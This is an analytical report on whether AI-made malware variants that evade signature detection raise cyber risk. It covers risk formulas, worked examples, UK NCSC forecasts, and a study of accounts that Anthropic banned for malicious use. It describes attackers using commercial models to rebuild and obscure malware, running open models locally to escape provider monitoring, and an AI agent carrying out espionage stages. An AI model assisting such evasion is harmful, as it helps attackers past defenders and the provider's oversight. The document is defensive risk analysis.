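Sharing a detection helps more when it covers more versions. If attackers send every victim a different file, sharing a rule that matches 100 versions can protect the next 99 victims, while sharing a hash protects none. AV-TEST notes that many malware samples are active only briefly, so a shared detection for one exact file may arrive after attackers have stopped using it.

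Defenders can't solve this by blocking every file they haven't seen before, because a new file on one computer is usually harmless. Van Liebergen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 94% of the files in an antivirus company's records appeared on only one device. Among those single-device files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones 80 to 1.

Attackers who use a commercial AI model also give its provider a chance to discover them. Anthropic says it disrupted GTG-20006's activity, improved its safeguards, and shared its findings with authorities and other companies. An antivirus company might have seen only the finished files, while Anthropic could see attackers using its model to rebuild them. Defenders lose that advantage if attackers run an open model on their own computers, as Akil and colleagues did in their experiment.

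## What does this imply for forecasts of AI's effect on cyber risk?

If attackers outpaced detection, the total harm from cyberattacks could rise several times over or hardly at all. A malicious file is only one part of an attack, and many intruders never use one. The evidence from 2026 supports forecasts of more attempts and more one-off tools, but it gives much weaker support to forecasts that damage will grow as fast as the number of malware variants.

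### How a forecast is built

A quantitative forecast usually multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this structure to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The paper, which came mainly from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, treats an attack as a series of steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every one. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 40% chance of running malware unnoticed, and then a 50% chance of reaching valuable data, the whole attack has a 10% chance of success.

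Dividing an attack into steps shows where it is most likely to fail. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of attackers who can rarely navigate large codebases without a language model. A model that helped with that step would raise the total risk far more than one that helped with a step attackers already find easy.

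A malware scanner may block an email attachment before the attacker gets in, stop a program on the first infected computer, or catch a tool that the intruder brings in later. Cheap variants can increase the number of attempts, because a group that spends less on each attack can try more targets, even if no single attempt becomes more likely to work.

### What happens if detection halves

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts in a year, 100 of them get into a network, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90% of malware until new variants cut that to 45%. These numbers and the three situations in the table are invented.

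| Situation | Harm at 90% detection | Harm at 45% detection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 intruders need malware, and nothing else stops them | $10 million | $55 million | $45 million (5.5 times the harm) |
| The same, but staff watching the network stop 90% of those who get past the scanner | $1 million | $5.5 million | $4.5 million (5.5 times the harm) |
| Only 20 intruders need malware, and nothing else stops any of them | $82 million | $91 million | $9 million (11% more harm) |

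In the second situation, harm grows by the same factor as in the first, but the increase in dollars is a tenth as large. In the third, the scanner never affected 80 of the intruders, so making it worse adds little harm. The increase also depends on how much malware the scanner caught to begin with. If the scanner in the first situation had caught only 20% of malware, halving that to 10% would have raised harm by an eighth.

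The example holds everything else fixed, but real attackers would adapt. Some intruders who now rely on stolen passwords might switch to malware if scanners got worse. If scanners improved, some attackers who use malware would switch to stolen passwords, so better detection would prevent less harm than the formula suggests.

### Intruders who need little malware

Many real attacks resemble the third situation. According to VPNCentral's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections involved no malware. That figure leaves out any malware CrowdStrike missed and doesn't show which intrusions did the most damage.

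The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Phishing is the most likely of these to involve a malicious file, but it often only collects a password. Intruders who get in by the other three routes may still install malware afterwards, so malware detection can still matter in those cases.

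AI-written malware can play only a small part in an intrusion, as a June 2026 case shows. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attack investigated by the security company Huntress. The attacker logged in through Windows' remote desktop service with stolen credentials, then ran an AI-written script that listed the organisation's users, computers and groups. The script was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" and still contained a placeholder for a server name. The attacker then used legitimate cloud tools to send data out.

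Paganini (2026), in *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware*, explains that the attacker's one-off script came from neither a public repository nor a known hacking toolkit, so no existing signature was likely to match it. Huntress rebuilt it from Windows logs that record the text of scripts as they run.

According to IT Security Guru's *Huntress Uncovers ‘Vibe-Coded’ Malware Used to Map Active Directory Environments* (2026), Huntress considers the case a meaningful shift in how attackers build tools. But the attack as a whole was ordinary. Even if a perfect signature had blocked the script, the attacker would still have been logged in with a valid password and could have collected the same information with public tools. Protecting the password or noticing an unusual login could have stopped the attack earlier.

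An AI-written script doesn't guarantee success. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes an intruder who ran a script that looked AI-generated and was so noisy that Huntress removed the intruder before the attack went further. Huntress concludes that AI can't make up for an attacker's lack of skill. One case is weak evidence for that, especially since models have improved so much since then.

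Attackers' speed also limits how much a new signature can help the first victim. VPNCentral reports that CrowdStrike puts the average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to another, at 29 minutes. Writing and checking a rule takes 40 minutes even by the optimistic estimate. A new signature therefore mainly protects later victims, and the first victim has to rely on monitoring that doesn't need a new rule.

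### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Attackers' requests to AI models give some idea of which steps AI is helping with. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to ATT&CK techniques.

| Activity | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
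| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Obscuring files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Malware is clearly one of the main things attackers want from a model. But the category is broad, covering custom scripts and even automated account management, and the study doesn't report how many of the 560 accounts in it produced a program that worked or got past a scanner. The figure for moving through networks may be low because intruders used existing tools instead of asking a model, not because they rarely do it.

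Anthropic also left accounts with too little detail to classify out of the sample, and it couldn't include attackers whom it had not noticed or who used other companies' models.

Attackers' use of the models changed during the year. Between the first and second halves, activity in the category that includes malware development fell by 12%, while searches for user accounts inside networks rose by 8.9%. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection of misuse may explain some of this last rise.

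Forecasters can't treat that rise as growth in harm. The usual risk formula multiplies its parts, so an attack with no victim scores zero. Anthropic's score adds them so that working malware is flagged even before anyone has used it. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is to succeed.

The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic's scoring gives such activities a high weight, which may explain part of the difference. Still, one case shows why these later steps matter. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum score although it used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in using an AI agent that carried out one stage after another and decided what to do next.

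Improvements at several steps of an attack compound. If an attack has three steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all three rises from 12.5% to 21.6%, an increase of almost three-quarters. An agent that helps a little with every step can therefore be more useful to an attacker than one that helps a lot with a single step that was already easy.

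### What SaferAI's models assume about detection

Murray and colleagues used scores on two tests of AI hacking ability to estimate how AI changes each number in their formula. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the total risk. The increase came mainly from more attempts in some scenarios, and from attempts that were more likely to succeed or more damaging in others.

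These models don't represent detection consistently. ATT&CK has a category for evading defences, but the models sometimes omit it or set its chance of success to 100%. This avoids counting the same obstacle twice, because the chance of running a program on a victim's computer already depends on whether a scanner stops it. The choice is reasonable, but it means a forecaster who learns that detection has improved can't update a model by changing one number.

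Neither of the two tests measures whether malware gets past a detector. One consists of 40 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or fix. The experts who turned scores into risk estimates therefore had to judge for themselves how well malware would evade detection. Better measurements of how long detection rules stay effective, or how many variants each one covers, would give them firmer evidence.

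Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates for one scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about chances of success. Easily produced malware variants could affect those quantities. The researchers also asked language models to play the experts, and the models often predicted smaller increases than the humans did. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and today's AI systems are far stronger than the ones the study treated as current.

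The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. GTG-20006's use of Claude shows that determined attackers can get a lot of help from a commercial model, but Anthropic's bans show that they can lose that access, which the models don't account for.

### The British government's forecasts

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged it "highly likely" that skilled attackers would use AI-enabled automation by 2027 to avoid detection and attack more targets. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%. The agency expected attackers to experiment with rapid changes to malware, which would make the attackers harder to track unless defenders also developed effective AI assistance.

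The first part has proved correct. The APT36 group made new variants daily, and GTG-20006 automated its rebuilding. As for the second, models that can reverse-engineer unfamiliar programs now exist, but many organisations don't yet have products built on them. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027.

The same assessment expected AI's most significant effect to come from finding and exploiting software flaws, not from disguising malware. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in attacks had already shrunk to days. If most of the added risk comes from finding and exploiting flaws, even a large improvement in malware detection would leave much of that risk in place.

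The NCSC's judgement that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before the end of 2027 now looks less reliable. GTG-1002's agent carried out large parts of an espionage campaign in 2025. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC reported on 1 December 2026 that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. Although neither event was a fully automated attack on a real organisation, both make such an attack more plausible.

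In November 2026, the NCSC extended its projections to 2028. It considers AI-powered malware highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by then, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A single attack would fulfil this forecast, even if ordinary malware would have worked just as well. The forecast covers what attackers will use and doesn't estimate how much extra harm AI will cause.

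The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders. They own the systems under attack, so they can record what happens on them, change them and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The Huntress case supports the point about recording, since the victim's own logs preserved the attacker's script. But the NCSC adds that the advantage is "not a given" and depends on investment.

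Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had sounded less hopeful six weeks earlier. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. Chismon was describing what defenders are doing now, which is compatible with the more hopeful view of what they could do. The false alarms in tests of detection agents support his concern, since a defender can't discard mistakes as freely as an attacker can.

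### Temporary and lasting advantages

Several forecasters expect AI to help attackers first and defenders later. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* describes AI as making attacks easier in the near term, with strong potential to improve defences in future. Guru and colleagues also expect a difficult transition followed by an advantage for defenders, who could use AI to find flaws before releasing new software.

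Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) gives a theoretical reason for this pattern. In its simple model of attacks on software flaws, increased investment by both sides helps attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels.

A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones that defenders missed:

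usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − p)

If each side independently finds 10% of 100 flaws, attackers have 9 they can use that defenders have missed. If better tools raise both shares to 50%, attackers have 25. At 90% they have 9 again, and at 99% they have about 1.

This reasoning works because the program has a limited number of flaws, whereas an attacker can always write another malware variant. More investment by both sides therefore doesn't necessarily favour defenders. The argument may apply better to behavioural rules, because attackers have fewer ways to change what malware does than how it is written.

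An attacker's advantage is probably temporary if it comes from tools that defenders could have but haven't yet installed, such as a program for reading an unfamiliar programming language. It is more likely to last if it comes from attackers' ability to test each variant before using it, because better security products won't remove that ability. The evidence for a temporary advantage is stronger because defenders' tools have improved quickly, but no study has followed the same attackers and defenders long enough to settle the question.

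Defenders can also reduce risk without detecting more malware. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, suggests using AI to make systems harder to attack and automate the response to attacks, as well as to improve detection. In the second row of the earlier table, staff who stopped intruders after the scanner failed prevented nine-tenths of the remaining harm.

### Organisations with old tools

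A forecast of average cyber risk can hide large differences between organisations. In its assessment to 2027, the NCSC judged it almost certain that there would be a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that become more vulnerable.

Suppose 100 intruders are spread evenly across organisations, and a quarter of the organisations have old products. All of them start with 90% detection, so 10 intruders succeed. New variants then cut detection to 45% at the organisations with old products but don't affect the other three-quarters. The number of intruders who succeed rises to about 21, so overall harm roughly doubles, and the organisations with old products suffer about 65% of it.

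The real proportion of vulnerable organisations is uncertain. As one indication, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, says that in 2024 the public sector reported 28% of its IT as "risky legacy" systems, which are old, hard to update and at high risk of attack. An organisation that can't update its systems may also struggle to run modern security products on them, although old technology doesn't always mean poor malware detection.

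Such organisations are exposed at other steps too. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure. An attacker who can get in easily, run malware unnoticed and move around freely faces no difficult step. These organisations might reduce risk more by installing available fixes than by buying a better scanner.

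### What should change a forecast

The most useful observations would connect new variants to actual harm, or show how long detections last against attackers who can respond to them.

| What to observe | Would raise estimates of AI's added risk | Would lower them |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tested on malware made after their release | Each rule covers fewer later variants than it used to | Rules keep working for months, even when attackers can test against them |
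| Investigations of serious incidents | Up-to-date products often missed a malicious file that the attack depended on | Attacks would have succeeded without the AI-written file |
| Time from a variant's first use to its detection on victims' computers | It grows as attackers automate | It shrinks as defenders automate |
| Attackers' use of AI agents | More agents move through networks and steal data | Most AI use stops at building tools |
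| Attacks on newly discovered flaws | They rise with the number of flaws found | They stay level while fixes increase |
| Differences between organisations | Losses rise at well-defended organisations too | Losses rise only where tools are old, and fall after upgrades |

There is already some evidence on the fifth row. Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin reported in both September and November 2026 that experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. Attackers may be slower to act than software makers, so a few months without such a rise are only weak evidence for the optimistic side.

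Official incident counts are harder to use. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast in January 2024 that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that in April 2026 the agency's head described the number of nationally significant incidents as "fairly steady", after 204 in the previous annual review. Constantin reports 80 for the year to August 2026. That large a fall is inconsistent with a steady count, so the NCSC may have changed what it includes. Even a consistent series couldn't show how many attacks there would have been without AI.

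Counts of AI use deserve even less weight. VPNCentral reports that CrowdStrike recorded an 89% increase in AI-enabled attacks. A criminal group that has broken into companies for years counts toward that figure once it uses a chatbot to write a script, whether or not the script helps it steal more.
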